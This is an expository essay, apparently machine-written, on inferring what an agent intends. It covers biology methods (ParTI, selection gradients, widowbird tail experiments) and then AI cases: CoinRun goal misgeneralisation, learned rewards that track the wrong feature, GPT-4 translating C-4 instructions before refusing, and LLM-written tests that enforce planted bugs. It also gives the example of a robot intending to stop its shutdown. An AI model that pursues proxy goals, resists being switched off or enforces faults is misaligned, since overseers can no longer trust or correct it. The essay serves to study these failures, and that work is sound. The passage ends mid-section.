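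ParTI reverses this argument. It reduces the measurements to a few combined axes, fits a shape with corners, and looks for features that are unusually common near each corner as clues to that corner's task. To test how well a triangle fits, it divides the triangle's area by the area of the tightest convex outline around the data. The closer this t-ratio is to 1, the better the fit. The program then repeatedly shuffles the values on each axis among the animals and fits a new triangle. The p-value is the proportion of shuffled data sets with a better fit than the real data.

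This shuffling treats every animal as an independent case. If three landlords each own twenty similar flats, a plot of the flats by size and furniture cost will show three clumps, and a triangle will fit neatly around them. Shuffling breaks up the clumps, so the real triangle looks significant by comparison. A search for features shared by the flats near each corner would then turn up the landlord's habits, such as a preferred style of doormat.

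### False triangles

Sun and Zhang, in *Rampant False Detection of Adaptive Phenotypic Optimization by ParTI-Based Pareto Front Inference* (2021), measured how often ParTI falsely detects optimization. They simulated traits that no selection had shaped, so every significant result was a false alarm. A sound test would give about 5 false alarms in 100.

| Simulated data | Data sets with a significant shape |
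|---|---|
| 100 species on a branching family tree | 75 of 100 |
| 100 species, all equally related | 0 of 100 |
| People from three partly separated populations | more than 95 of 100 |
| The same populations with ten times the migration | 0 of 100 |
| Unrelated individuals, analysed once | 4 of 100 |
| Unrelated individuals, best of 40 analyses | 81 of 100 |

The first four rows show that relatedness causes most of the false alarms. ParTI's developers had suggested being suspicious of a shape whose corners lack distinctive features, so Sun and Zhang simulated another 100 random traits on each tree and searched them for such features. In 72 of the 75 false alarms, every corner had at least one distinctive feature, because related species share features of all kinds.

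The last row concerns the choices a researcher makes before running the program, such as which traits to leave out. If 40 analyses were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 87%. The Weizmann Institute's *Pareto Task Inference (ParTI) method* page recommends exploring new data with a fast version of the program and then confirming the result with the full version. If a researcher uses the same data for both, the final p-value doesn't account for the earlier analyses.

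Sun and Zhang also analysed real data from 1,484 strains of yeast, each missing one gene. The strains had not had time to adapt to the loss, yet ParTI found a triangle (p = 0.002) whose corners seemed to represent mitochondria, carbohydrate metabolism and protein synthesis. It found nearly the same triangle in repeated measurements of ordinary yeast, which suggests that much of the pattern came from differences between batches. Sun and Zhang admit that the triangle became significant only after they had tried a couple of ways of preparing the data. The case is therefore a weaker example of relatedness producing a false triangle, but it shows well how easily an analyst can find one.

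Mikami and Iwasaki (2021), in *The flipping t-ratio test*, reached a similar conclusion and proposed a replacement test, which uses the family tree to generate comparison data with the same independent contrasts as the real data. When they applied it to the published data on finch beaks, ammonite shells and the life histories of mammals, none of the triangles remained significant. The biologist Pim Edelaar had also pointed out in 2013 that the finch data contained at most six independent points, because the many birds measured came from only six species.

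### The developers' reply

Adler and colleagues, who include ParTI's developers, call these criticisms "baseless". They do accept that shuffling traits among related species can make a triangle look more significant than it is, but they argue that this did not produce the published results.

Their best evidence comes from ammonites, extinct relatives of squid with coiled shells. Only five genera in the data survived a mass extinction 359 million years ago, and only two survived another 252 million years ago. Both times, the later ammonites spread to fill statistically the same triangle of shell shapes. This uses the comparative method properly because it compares separate expansions from a few survivors. The repeated result suggests that something kept ammonite shells within those limits. That could have been competition between three tasks, but it could also have been the range of shapes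 a coiled shell can physically take.

Adler and colleagues also found a serious fault in the flipping test. It generated imaginary ammonites with trait values sometimes ten or more times outside the real range, and the resulting triangles averaged 13 times the area of the original. They propose SibSwap, a test that exchanges trait values only between the closest relatives. In the tree of four species, it could swap the second trait of species 1 and 2, giving (2, 1) and (3, 3), but it would never give species 1 a value from species 3. The sizes of the contrasts stay the same, and no value falls outside the real range. With SibSwap, p was 0.012 for the ammonites and 0.024 for the mammals. On simulated random evolution, it rejected false triangles about as well as the flipping test.

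SibSwap improves on the original shuffling, but a low p-value shows only that close relatives fit the triangle better before their traits are swapped than after. Swapping also breaks links between traits that the same genes affect, and it can create combinations that no animal could have. So the real data might fit better for reasons unrelated to tasks. Success on data like Sun and Zhang's simulated trees does not rule this out, because the traits in those trees evolved independently of one another. The reply also leaves the finches untested.

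Adler and colleagues are more convincing about populations. They found no significant association between patients' ancestry and the corners in their cancer data. When they shuffled traits only within each ancestry group, the triangle in Sun and Zhang's simulated populations was no longer significant (p = 0.09), but the triangle from a type of brain tumour was (p < 0.001). Ancestry is therefore a poor explanation for the tumour triangle, though other kinds of relatedness could still contribute to it.

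They defend their choice of analysis by saying that every method needs some data preparation, and that they published results only if reasonable alternatives gave the same answer. Sun and Zhang's simulation shows how much depends on researchers reporting everything they tried, but it does not show that anyone searched for a significant result.

The two sides also read the yeast data differently. Adler and colleagues suggest that batches of ordinary yeast grew in slightly different conditions and responded as yeast has evolved to respond, so the triangle would be real. When they analysed only the 703 strains whose gene activity clearly differed from normal, the triangle was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.64). Their hypothesis is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the result. If a triangle in data meant to contain none can also count as adaptation, the theory becomes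 harder to test. Checking their explanation would require deliberately varying the growing conditions.

### Pareto task inference in 2026

Biologists now use ParTI mostly on single cells. Crowley, Alon and Quake (2026), in *Pareto optimality reveals an atlas of cellular archetypes*, applied it to gene activity in 309,193 human cells from 14 donors. They analysed each cell type separately in each tissue of each donor, so that differences between donors or tissues could not create the corners. They also removed genes that tissue handling is known to disturb. Of the 440 resulting data sets, 247 had a significant shape, compared with about 22 expected by chance.

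A cell type counted as well fitted if at least half of the donors who had it showed a significant shape, and 82 of 110 cell types passed. Of those 82, 47 were judged on only one or two data sets. Among the 39 cell types with three or more data sets, 35 passed.

Crowley and colleagues conclude that statistical noise did not produce the shapes, because all 864 corners had genes that were unusually active nearby. This check is weak because the axes of the plot come from the activity of the same genes, so cells at its edges will tend to differ in gene activity whatever caused the shape. Crowley and colleagues also say that their only assumption is that fitness increases with performance, but to derive shapes with straight edges, Sheftel and colleagues needed further assumptions about how performance declines.

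The recurrence of corners across donors and tissues is better evidence, because it is unlikely to be an accident of one sample. Macrophages, immune cells that engulf microbes and debris, had four recurring corners, including one for displaying fragments of invaders to other immune cells and one for inflammation. But all 14 donors inherited the same human programme of cell development, so they are not 14 independent pieces of evidence about why the pattern evolved. Cells within a tissue are also related, through the divisions that produced them. And a corner need not be a specialism. One of the six corners for natural killer cells, which destroy infected cells, consists of dividing cells, and this may be a stage that many natural killer cells pass through.

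Current software makes such analyses much faster. *ParTIpy* (Schäfer, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) can fit six archetypes to a million cells in under two minutes by working from a tenth of them. In one example, the researchers correctly counted each heart, rather than each cell, as a case. They had about 147,000 fibroblasts, the cells that form scar tissue, from 26 diseased hearts and 16 others. They averaged the cells within each heart before comparing the two groups, which left 42 cases.

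The test of the shape itself has no such protection, because it still shuffles individual cells, and ParTIpy's significance function has no setting for a family tree or for groups of related samples. The result can also depend on how the fit is measured. In ParTIpy's *Quickstart*, a tutorial with 1,999 mouse liver cells, the p-value is 0.0 for how far the cells fall outside the shape but 0.13 for the t-ratio. The tutorial then interprets the corners.

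Researchers also differ over how to prepare the data. Adler and colleagues cited taking the logarithm of gene activity as an example of standard practice, and Schäfer and colleagues do so. Crowley and colleagues avoid it because it changes the distances between cells and could bend straight edges. Both choices are defensible, but Alon co-authored one study and Adler the other, so even the method's developers have not settled on a procedure. Having to choose one before seeing the data would leave a researcher less room to find a triangle by trying alternatives.

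The critics were right that the original test produces far too many false alarms when samples are related, and the developers were right that the first replacement was faulty. We still don't know whether the published triangles reflect tasks. Sun and Zhang simulated only traits without selection, so their results show how often ParTI finds tasks that aren't there, but not how often it finds real ones. A fairer trial would simulate evolution with and without selection on the same family trees, using traits that vary together as real ones do, and give the data to analysts who didn't know which was which.

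## Separating a target from features that occur with it

Comparing independent cases can't separate two features that almost always occur together. For example, birds with long wings tend to be heavy, and Alice's shortest routes tend to have carpet. If selection or a person favoured only one of the two features, the observer needs another way to find out which.

### Total and direct selection

In 1983 the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published a statistical method for separating the target of selection from traits that occur with it in wild animals. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, describes it as partly a reply to Gould and Lewontin's complaint about adaptive stories without evidence. The chin study estimated selection gradients from reconstructed ancestors, whereas Lande and Arnold's method needs only measurements of individuals and a record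 of which ones survived or bred.

The researcher first calculates each trait's selection differential, S, which is the average among the survivors minus the average before selection, in standard deviations. This is the total effect, and it includes any selection on other traits that happen to accompany this one. The direct effects are the selection gradients, β, and their formula has the same form as in the chin study:

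β = P⁻¹ S

where P is the table of correlations between the traits.

Suppose wing length and weight correlate at 0.8 in a flock of birds, and after a hard winter their differentials are 0.40 and 0.32. With two traits, the formula becomes

direct effect on wings = (0.40 − 0.8 × 0.32) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.144 / 0.36 = 0.40

direct effect on weight = (0.32 − 0.8 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0 / 0.36 = 0

The survivors were heavier than average, but only because they had longer wings. Selection carried weight along.

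As in the earlier example of the shrinking jaw, the correction can reverse the sign of an effect. One of Lande and Arnold's examples used bugs that Arnold had collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm. According to lecture notes from the University of Connecticut, the size of the thorax (the middle part of the body) had a total differential of −0.06, so it seemed to make almost no difference to survival. Its direct effect was +0.58, which means that a large thorax helped a bug survive. But bugs with a large thorax also tended to have long wings, which made survival less likely, with a direct effect of −0.74.

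These effects were strong. Svensson reports an average gradient of 0.16 across thousands of published estimates, meaning that an individual's relative success changes by 16% for each standard deviation of change in the trait. Allowing for sampling error might reduce this average to 0.05.

### Where the regression fails

The method gives imprecise estimates when two traits are highly correlated. The variance of each estimate is proportional to 1 / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the traits. Compared with uncorrelated traits, the variance is 2.8 times as large at a correlation of 0.8 and about 50 times as large at 0.99. If 400 birds are enough to measure a typical gradient well when the traits are uncorrelated, a study would need about 20,000 to measure it as precisely at a correlation of 0.99.

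When two traits are this closely correlated, small measurement errors can change which one gets the credit. If wings and weight correlated at 0.99 and the differentials were 0.400 and 0.396, the formula would again give all the credit to wings. If the second differential were 0.400, each trait would get half, and at 0.404 weight would get nearly all of it. Field biologists can't measure survival accurately enough to tell these cases apart.

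A larger sample doesn't help if the real target is missing from the data, as the teeth were in the chin study. If nobody had measured the birds' wings, the estimated direct effect of weight would have been 0.32, with no sign of an error in the results. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) compare this method with one based on the genetic covariance between a trait and reproductive success. The second method isn't limited to measured traits, but it can't separate direct from indirect selection.

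The missing factor may be an animal's condition rather than a trait in the usual sense. Well-fed animals may grow larger ornaments and also leave more young, so the ornament appears to cause their success. Researchers can add condition to the regression if they can measure it. Svensson cites Thomas Mitchell-Olds and Ruth Shaw, who in 1987 recommended treating any gradient as a provisional hypothesis that still has to be tested by experiment.

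A means can also have a gradient of zero. Suppose deeper beaks let birds eat faster, and eating faster keeps them alive. A regression that includes both traits attributes the whole effect to feeding speed and gives beak depth a gradient of zero, the same as weight, even though beak depth helped the birds survive and weight did not. To tell these two cases apart, the researcher needs to know which trait causes which, and the correlations alone don't show this.

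The biologist Alan Grafen raised the more basic objection that Lande and Arnold's method detects selection now in progress, while most biologists want to explain traits that already exist, such as the big antlers of red deer. Svensson replies that if a trait is now at its best value, selection should be acting against individuals on either side of it, and the method can detect that too. He is right about the trait's current use, but the method can't show what the antlers were for when they evolved, and it works only if individuals differ in the trait. Grafen recommended experiments instead, such as adding spots to butterflies' wings or removing them.

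### Changing one feature alone

The standard example of such an experiment concerns the long-tailed widowbird of the African grasslands. Breeding males have tails about half a metre long, while females have short ones. Darwin had proposed that such ornaments evolve because females prefer them, but a century later there was little field evidence for this. Observing that long-tailed males had more mates would not have shown that females prefer long tails, because healthier males might both grow longer tails and attract more females for some other reason.

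In *Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird*, Andersson (1982) changed tail length experimentally. He divided 36 males in the Kenyan highlands into nine groups of four with similar tails and territories, and randomly assigned the treatments within each group. In each group, he cut one male's tail to about 14 centimetres and glued the removed feathers to another male's tail, lengthening it by 20 to 30 centimetres. As controls, he cut the third male's tail and glued it back at its original length, and gave the fourth only coloured leg rings.

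Andersson explained in an interview with Sridhar (2017), *Revisiting Andersson 1982*, that he had first planned to use only the ringed birds as controls, but began to worry that cutting and gluing might affect a male's success regardless of tail length. The second control separates the effect of length from that of the operation.

He measured success by searching the grass for nests, since females build in the territory of the male they choose. Stanford University's *Sexual Selection* reports that the males did not differ significantly before the treatment. Afterwards, the males with lengthened tails gained more new nests than either control group, and those with shortened tails gained the fewest. The shortened males kept their territories as long as the others did, which counts against the rival explanation that long tails help males compete with one another.

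Andersson assigned tail lengths to the males at random, so tail length was no longer correlated with health, age or any other trait, except by chance. He therefore did not need to measure those traits or even think of them, which is the main advantage of random assignment over regression.

The experiment still has limits, some of which Andersson mentioned to Sridhar. DNA tests of paternity did not yet exist, so he could not check who had fathered the young in each nest. He also could not find out why females prefer long tails. A longer tail makes a male visible from further away, so changing its length also changes his visibility. Visibility is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because females spend a long time comparing males before they choose, but separating its effect from that of length itself would take another experiment.

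A preference can also exist without showing in any outcome. In *Exaggerated Traits and Breeding Success in Widowbirds*, Gibson describes a later experiment on a related species whose males have short tails. Sarah Pryke and Staffan Andersson gave some males 22-centimetre tails and reported that these females were biased towards long tails too. Anyone who inferred the females' preferences from ordinary males would have missed this one.

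In a house, the observer could move the carpet to see whether Alice's route moves with it. As a control, like the reglued tail, the observer should also lift the carpet on another day and put it back exactly where it was, in case the disturbance alone changes how Alice walks.

### Whether the agent would have acted differently

When the process is a person, we can also ask whether she would have acted differently if her action had not produced this effect. If Alice would stop watering her plants once water no longer made them grow, she was aiming at their growth. If she would keep watering them even if the pots stopped leaving rings on the windowsill, the rings were a side effect.

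Asking whether someone would still have acted without a particular effect gives the wrong answer when she has more reasons than she needs. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman who gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and reduce her taxes. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter. Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 2 to her and the money is worth 3, so that giving is worth 6 − 3 = 3. If any one benefit were removed, giving would still be worth 1 and she would still do it. The test therefore implies that she aimed at none of the three.

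Ward and colleagues turn the question around and ask which outcomes, if they were going to happen anyway, would make some other action just as good. If one benefit were certain, keeping the money would be worth 2, which is less than 3. If two were certain, it would be worth 4. Any two are therefore enough, and since each benefit belongs to such a pair, she intended all three. The newsletter belongs to no such pair, because its presence makes no difference. In symbols, an agent that did a intended the outcomes in a set Y if, for some alternative a′,

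U(a) ≤ U(a′, with Y fixed as a would have made it)

and no smaller set would satisfy this. U is the value the agent expects. The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which each outcome is fixed, so that an agent doesn't get credit for a result that luck would have produced whatever it did.

This approach comes from research on moral judgement. In *Inference of intention and permissibility in moral decision making* (2015), Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues represented a decision as an influence diagram, a graph that connects a choice to its effects and to what the person values. They inferred intentions by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. They used the model to explain people's judgements about trolley problems, in which somebody can save several people but another person dies as a result.

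A later definition, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, had a flaw that Ward and colleagues illustrate with a video app. The app's algorithm tries to maximize viewing time, and the best result for it is a user who falls asleep with the app running. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the algorithm intends this, even though it can't make anyone fall asleep. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent can intend only what it believes it can affect.

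In an example from Ward and colleagues, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car as a side effect. Their test classifies the car's destruction as unintended, but it deliberately counts the fire, which is a means, as intended along with the payout, which is the target. Designers would want to know about intended means, for example if a robot sent to fetch coffee intends to stop people switching it off on the way. Because the test counts both means and targets as intended, telling them apart requires a second question.

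| Result of the fire | Would he still light it if this were going to happen anyway? | Would he want this if it led to nothing else? | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance money | No | Yes | Target |
| Burnt garage | No | No | Means |
| Neighbour's burnt car | Yes | No | Side effect |

The middle row depends on the assumption that the insurer would also pay for an accidental fire. The analysis in the first row stops at the money, although he presumably wants it for something. Apples in a basket may likewise be Alice's target or a means to a pie, depending on how far ahead the observer looks.

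He may also dislike his neighbour and be delighted about the car. If the money was reason enough for the fire, the definition still classes the car as a side effect. That is a sensible account of why he acted, but a robot designed to learn what someone likes needs more information than their reasons for acting.

### Testing intentions by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a related test to decide whether something is an agent. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. If somebody bricked up the purple door, Alice would stop walking towards it, whereas a ball rolling towards the door would keep rolling. The paper also gives an algorithm for finding agents from experimental data.

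Ward and colleagues build on this to infer intentions without knowing what the agent values. The observer makes an outcome certain and watches whether the agent's behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues prove that this test gives the same answer as their definition if the agent responds optimally whenever an outcome is made certain this way, and departs from its usual behaviour only when doing so benefits it.

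They apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. Other researchers had trained an AI agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin in front of the agent, it still ran on to the end of the level. By this test, the coin was not its reason for running there. An agent trained on levels with coins in many places did change its route. Varying the coin's position during training had separated the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the level, much as Andersson's scissors and glue separated tail length from health.

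Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023. They instructed it to get the user to say "banana", and it began to hint at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but carried on if the user had mentioned an apple. Like the reglued tail, the apple is a control, because it changes the conversation without bringing about the outcome.

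Another of their tests lacked such a control. They asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Read literally, this means that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach somebody to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognized the instructions until the added sentence mentioned C-4, or that the mention made avoiding harm outweigh being helpful. A third version that mentioned C-4 without saying that the user knew how to make it would have shown whether the mention alone caused the refusal.

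An agent's mistaken beliefs can also mislead an observer. In a well-known philosophical example, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but did not intend to kill him that way. An observer who knows who the pedestrian was and assumes the driver knew too will wrongly conclude that he hit his uncle on purpose.

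Real interventions can also differ from the ones in the definition. To find out whether Alice picks apples in order to have two in the basket, the observer might put two there overnight. If she then stays indoors, that is good evidence that she does. If she goes out and picks two more, she may enjoy picking, or she may want four apples. The intervention in the definition would hold the basket at two whatever she did, but putting two apples there still lets her add more.

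### Learned rewards that follow the wrong feature

People often teach AI systems what they want by judging which of two attempts at a task is better. The system then fits a reward function that predicts these judgments. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* calls it reward confusion when the function relies on a feature that merely accompanies success.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* shows that such an error can be very hard to detect. The researchers used simulated robots with a known true reward and generated 52,326 comparisons from that reward for each task. They tested the learned reward on new comparisons, then trained a robot to maximize it.

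| Task | New comparisons judged correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Poor training of the robots doesn't explain the failures. In the reaching task, the learned reward gave 45 points to the failing robot and only 3 to the robot trained on the true reward.

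In most of the feeding task's examples, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. Suppose it stopped 10, 5 or 0 centimetres short. The distance to the mouth ranks these attempts correctly, but so does a signed number that goes down as the spoon moves forward and becomes negative once it passes the mouth. The learned reward relied largely on the signed number. A spoon 20 centimetres behind the patient's head then scores −20, which counts as better than 0, so the reward favoured moving the spoon there.

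New data protected the observer of Alice's mugs from overfitting, but it doesn't help here because the new comparisons came from the same kind of attempt, and the signed number and the distance still agreed in nearly all of them. The two diverged only when the robot began to pursue the reward. A useful test would include attempts that move the spoon past the mouth, even if a competent robot would never make them.

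Larger models were not reliably better, and a penalty for straying from the original examples made performance worse. For the scratching task, adding a feature that directly recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch helped most, but a designer can add that feature only by already knowing what counts as success. The researchers also suggest actively choosing comparisons whose answers separate features that usually occur together, though they explored this only briefly.

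### Choosing a question

The same principle applies to questions for Alice. Suppose her mugs are on a low shelf beside the kettle, and the observer thinks it equally likely that she wants them near the kettle or wants them low down. A good question is one whose likely answer depends on which goal she has. The chances of a yes in this table are invented, and the other figures are calculated using Bayes' rule.

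| Question | Chance of yes if she wants them near the kettle | Chance of yes if she wants them low | Probability of "near the kettle" after yes | After no | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you like the mugs where they are? | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Would a high shelf by the kettle suit you? | 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% | 0.28 |
| If the kettle moved, would you move the mugs too? | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 0.53 |

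The last column measures how much an answer reduces the observer's uncertainty on average:

information = H(answer) − average of H(answer) given each goal

For a yes-or-no question, H is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. Asking whether she likes the mugs where they are can't separate the two goals, because both explain the present arrangement. A yes to the high shelf would be slightly more decisive than a yes to moving the kettle. But the high shelf is the worse question, because she will probably say no, and the observer would learn much less from a no. This comparison doesn't consider whether any of these questions is worth interrupting her for.

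This calculation covers only the goals on the observer's list. The mugs might be there because the cupboard is full, and Alice could answer all three questions truthfully without revealing that. "Why do you keep them there?" is harder to score, but Alice could answer it with a reason nobody had thought of.

Her answers may also be wrong. If she gives the opposite of her real answer one time in ten, a yes about moving the kettle raises the probability to 82% instead of 90%. Asking again would catch a slip of the tongue but not a misunderstanding, which she would probably repeat. If the question is hypothetical, she may also sincerely say she would move the mugs and then never get round to it.

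Some errors in the answers are hard to detect afterwards. In the reward-learning experiments, simulated people sometimes chose the worse example, slightly underweighted early events, or declined to compare two bad attempts. The robot's performance fell sharply, even though the learned reward still predicted new comparisons accurately. When the simulated people skipped pairs of bad attempts, the learned reward scored at least as well on new comparisons as one learned from perfect answers, yet the resulting robot performed much worse. If nobody ever says which of two bad results is worse, the system has little to guide it when it can't get a good one.

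An honest and correct answer can mislead an observer who is missing the feature it depends on. In one version of the feeding task, the comparisons depended on the food, but the learned reward had no information about it. The robot brought the spoon neatly to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward included the food. Similarly, if Alice prefers one shelf because the other wobbles, and the observer has recorded only the shelves' heights, her answers will look like a preference about height.

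## Auditing an AI system with planted faults

Questions and experiments can test a particular guess about what somebody wanted, but a designer also needs to know how often a system's guesses are wrong. This is hard to measure in an ordinary home because nobody has a complete list of what its owner wanted. An auditor can plant features that nobody wanted in the environment, let the system infer what people intended, and count how often it treats the planted features as goals.

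Software suits this kind of audit because the auditor can add a fault to a working program and keep the original as a record of what the program should do. If the AI system's job is to write tests, its guesses about the code's purpose are also easy to read. A test compares the code's result with an expected value, so whoever writes it must decide what the code is for. *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs* (Mathews and Nagappan, 2024) describes a function named find_sum that should have added two numbers but also added 1 to the result. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, wrote tests for it that required the sum of 1 and 2 to be 4.

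### Planting faults in three projects

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, carried out a large audit of this kind on the Python libraries SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They studied regression tests, which developers rerun after every change to check that nothing has broken. A test that expects a faulty result passes as long as the fault remains and fails when somebody fixes it.

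The researchers started with 145 accepted pull requests (sets of changes that developers propose for a project) and treated the accepted code as correct. They then made 60,780 faulty versions, each with one small mechanical edit, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus or changing a constant.

Two filters removed most of these faults. The researchers first ran each project's own tests and dropped any fault the tests caught, since developers would probably have noticed it before accepting the change. Some of the remaining edits might not have changed what the program did, so the researchers showed a language model the correct and faulty versions together. They kept a fault only if the model could, within eight attempts, write a test that told the two versions apart. This left 17,538 faults.

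The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then wrote regression tests for the faulty versions. It is a small Anthropic model from October 2025, much weaker than the best models of late 2026. It was given the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it and the differences between them, but not the correct version. It had up to six turns to produce a test that passed on the faulty code, and received the result of each attempt. Charoosaei and colleagues ran the 16,416 tests on the faulty and correct versions and sorted them into four categories.

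| Category | On the faulty version | On the correct version | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Fault-enforcing tests are cases of spurious teleology, because they require the program to keep doing something nobody intended. One planted fault in SciPy reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function ended in an error. The model wrote a test that required the error. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests required some kind of error, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing tests.

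Enforcing tests were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as revealing ones. Faults in the same pull request are not independent cases, so the researchers estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole pull requests. In SciPy, the range for enforcing tests was wide, from 8.4% to 26.2%, but its lower end was above the upper end for revealing tests, 4.7%. The range for enforcing tests was also entirely above the range for revealing tests in the other two projects. At least one planted fault led to an enforcing test in 92 of the 145 pull requests.

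The model had also seen the code from before the pull request, so it might have expected the program to keep its old behaviour, which a planted fault might have happened to restore. Charoosaei and colleagues checked this by running the enforcing tests on the older code. This coincidence explained only 0.2% of the cases they could compare.

### How long the errors last

Charoosaei and colleagues measured how long tests keep enforcing faults by planting each fault again in later versions of the project and rerunning its test. At the end of the history they studied, 83 to 91% of the tests still enforced their faults. Nearly all the others were no longer counted because developers had rewritten the faulty code. The generated tests began to reveal the fault in only 7 of 2,480 cases.

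These figures are less surprising than they look because the researchers kept putting the fault back and assumed that nobody would review the test. Little could change unless developers rewrote the code around the fault. A more informative result is that the project's own tests would eventually have exposed the fault in 36% of cases in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

The researchers also simulated projects that accepted one faulty change after another, along with the tests enforcing them. The SciPy simulations ended with an average of 13 faults in the code, and enforcing tests still protected 12 of them. Across the three projects, enforcing tests still protected 83 to 92% of the faults. The faults rarely interfered with each other. In 44,974 runs, other faults made a test stop accepting its own fault only 55 times. The projects' own tests caught at least 14 to 30% of the accumulated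 faults. Charoosaei and colleagues describe the simulation as a deliberately harsh stress test, and it doesn't predict how quickly real projects accumulate faults.

### What planted faults can stand for

Developers' mistakes often involve misunderstanding the task, which is hard to imitate by swapping a plus for a minus. When Charoosaei and colleagues read the fault-revealing tests, they found that many had caught obvious and unrealistic faults, so they suspect the model would reveal even fewer real faults.

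There is some evidence that planted faults are a useful substitute for real ones in studies of software testing. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) compared 11 models on real bugs from Java projects. When the models wrote tests from correct code, the number of planted faults their tests caught gave a useful indication of which models would catch more real bugs. But those faults were planted after the tests were written, whereas in an audit the fault is already there when testing begins. Zhao and colleagues point out that their measure doesn't apply to code that is already faulty, because it requires every test to pass before any faults are planted.

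The second filter shows that a test can detect the fault, but the model that wrote that test had seen the correct version. Someone who sees only the faulty code may have no way to know what the programmer intended. If an edit changes a tolerance from 0.5 to 0.6, and no comment or document mentions the right value, a test that enforces 0.6 may be the best anyone could write. The audit would still count it as an error. Asking experienced programmers to infer the intended result from the same faulty code would show how many of the errors were avoidable.

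### Separating the model from the procedure

Many tools that write regression tests accept a test only if it passes on the code they are given. If that code is faulty, an accepted test must be either weak or enforcing. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the tests that still failed after the last turn, which such tools would have discarded, and all the revealing tests came from this group. So the figure of 2.4 to 4.8% does not measure how often the model recognized a fault. The model may often have written a correct test and then, when the test failed, changed the expected value because the procedure required a pass.

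Their results look worse under the usual rule. Among the tests that passed on the faulty code, 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas enforced the fault, and none could reveal it.

The study by Mathews and Nagappan suggests how much difference the rule can make. They used 287 faulty programs that students had written for an introductory Python course, so the mistakes were real. Copilot wrote one set of tests for each program without running them. Of these, 194 failed on the student's program and passed on a correct solution, and only 12 did the reverse, enforcing the fault. Two other tools, CoverAgent and CoverUp, discarded or repaired failing tests, and 60% of CoverAgent's final sets and 68% of CoverUp's enforced the fault. The study also included a real bug from SymPy, a mathematics library that had the wrong Morse code for the digit 1 for more than three years. CoverAgent and CoverUp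 both discarded the tests that encoded a 1.

The contrast with Copilot is probably exaggerated. If a Copilot test set contained both a revealing test and an enforcing test, it failed on both versions and counted as neither revealing nor enforcing. The tools may also have used different models.

The rule cannot explain everything, because models rely on faulty code even when nothing requires a test to pass. In an early demonstration, *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) asked models whether a given expected result was correct. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, accepted 60% of the correct results when it saw the correct code and 47% when it saw a faulty version. Warning it that the code might contain bugs did not change the pattern. When the researchers later repeated the experiment with the newer GPT-5-mini, it accepted 92% with the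 correct code and 65% with the faulty code, a drop twice as large. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) similarly concluded that generated tests are better suited to protecting mature code.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026), a follow-up involving two of the same researchers, removed the rule that tests must pass but still let its five models repair tests that would not compile. The models worked on short programming tasks, and the faulty programs were also written by models. Tests based only on the task description detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code.

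Giving the models the description as well as the code improved detection by only 1.9 percentage points over the code alone. Even deliberately vague descriptions worked better without the code than full descriptions did with it. The problem seems to lie in the expected values. Tests based only on the description were often less likely than the others to trigger the faulty behaviour, yet they detected more faults. A model that had seen the code could choose an input that triggered the fault and then record the faulty result as the right answer.

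So both the model and the procedure contribute to the error, but we can't yet say how much each does in the audit of SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. The follow-up also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, whose detection fell by 9 points when it was shown the code along with the description. But the follow-up's tasks and faults differed from the audit's, so we can't subtract one result from the other. A direct measurement would use the same model and faults, and separately vary whether the model sees the faulty code and whether its tests must pass on that code.

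### When models ignore the code

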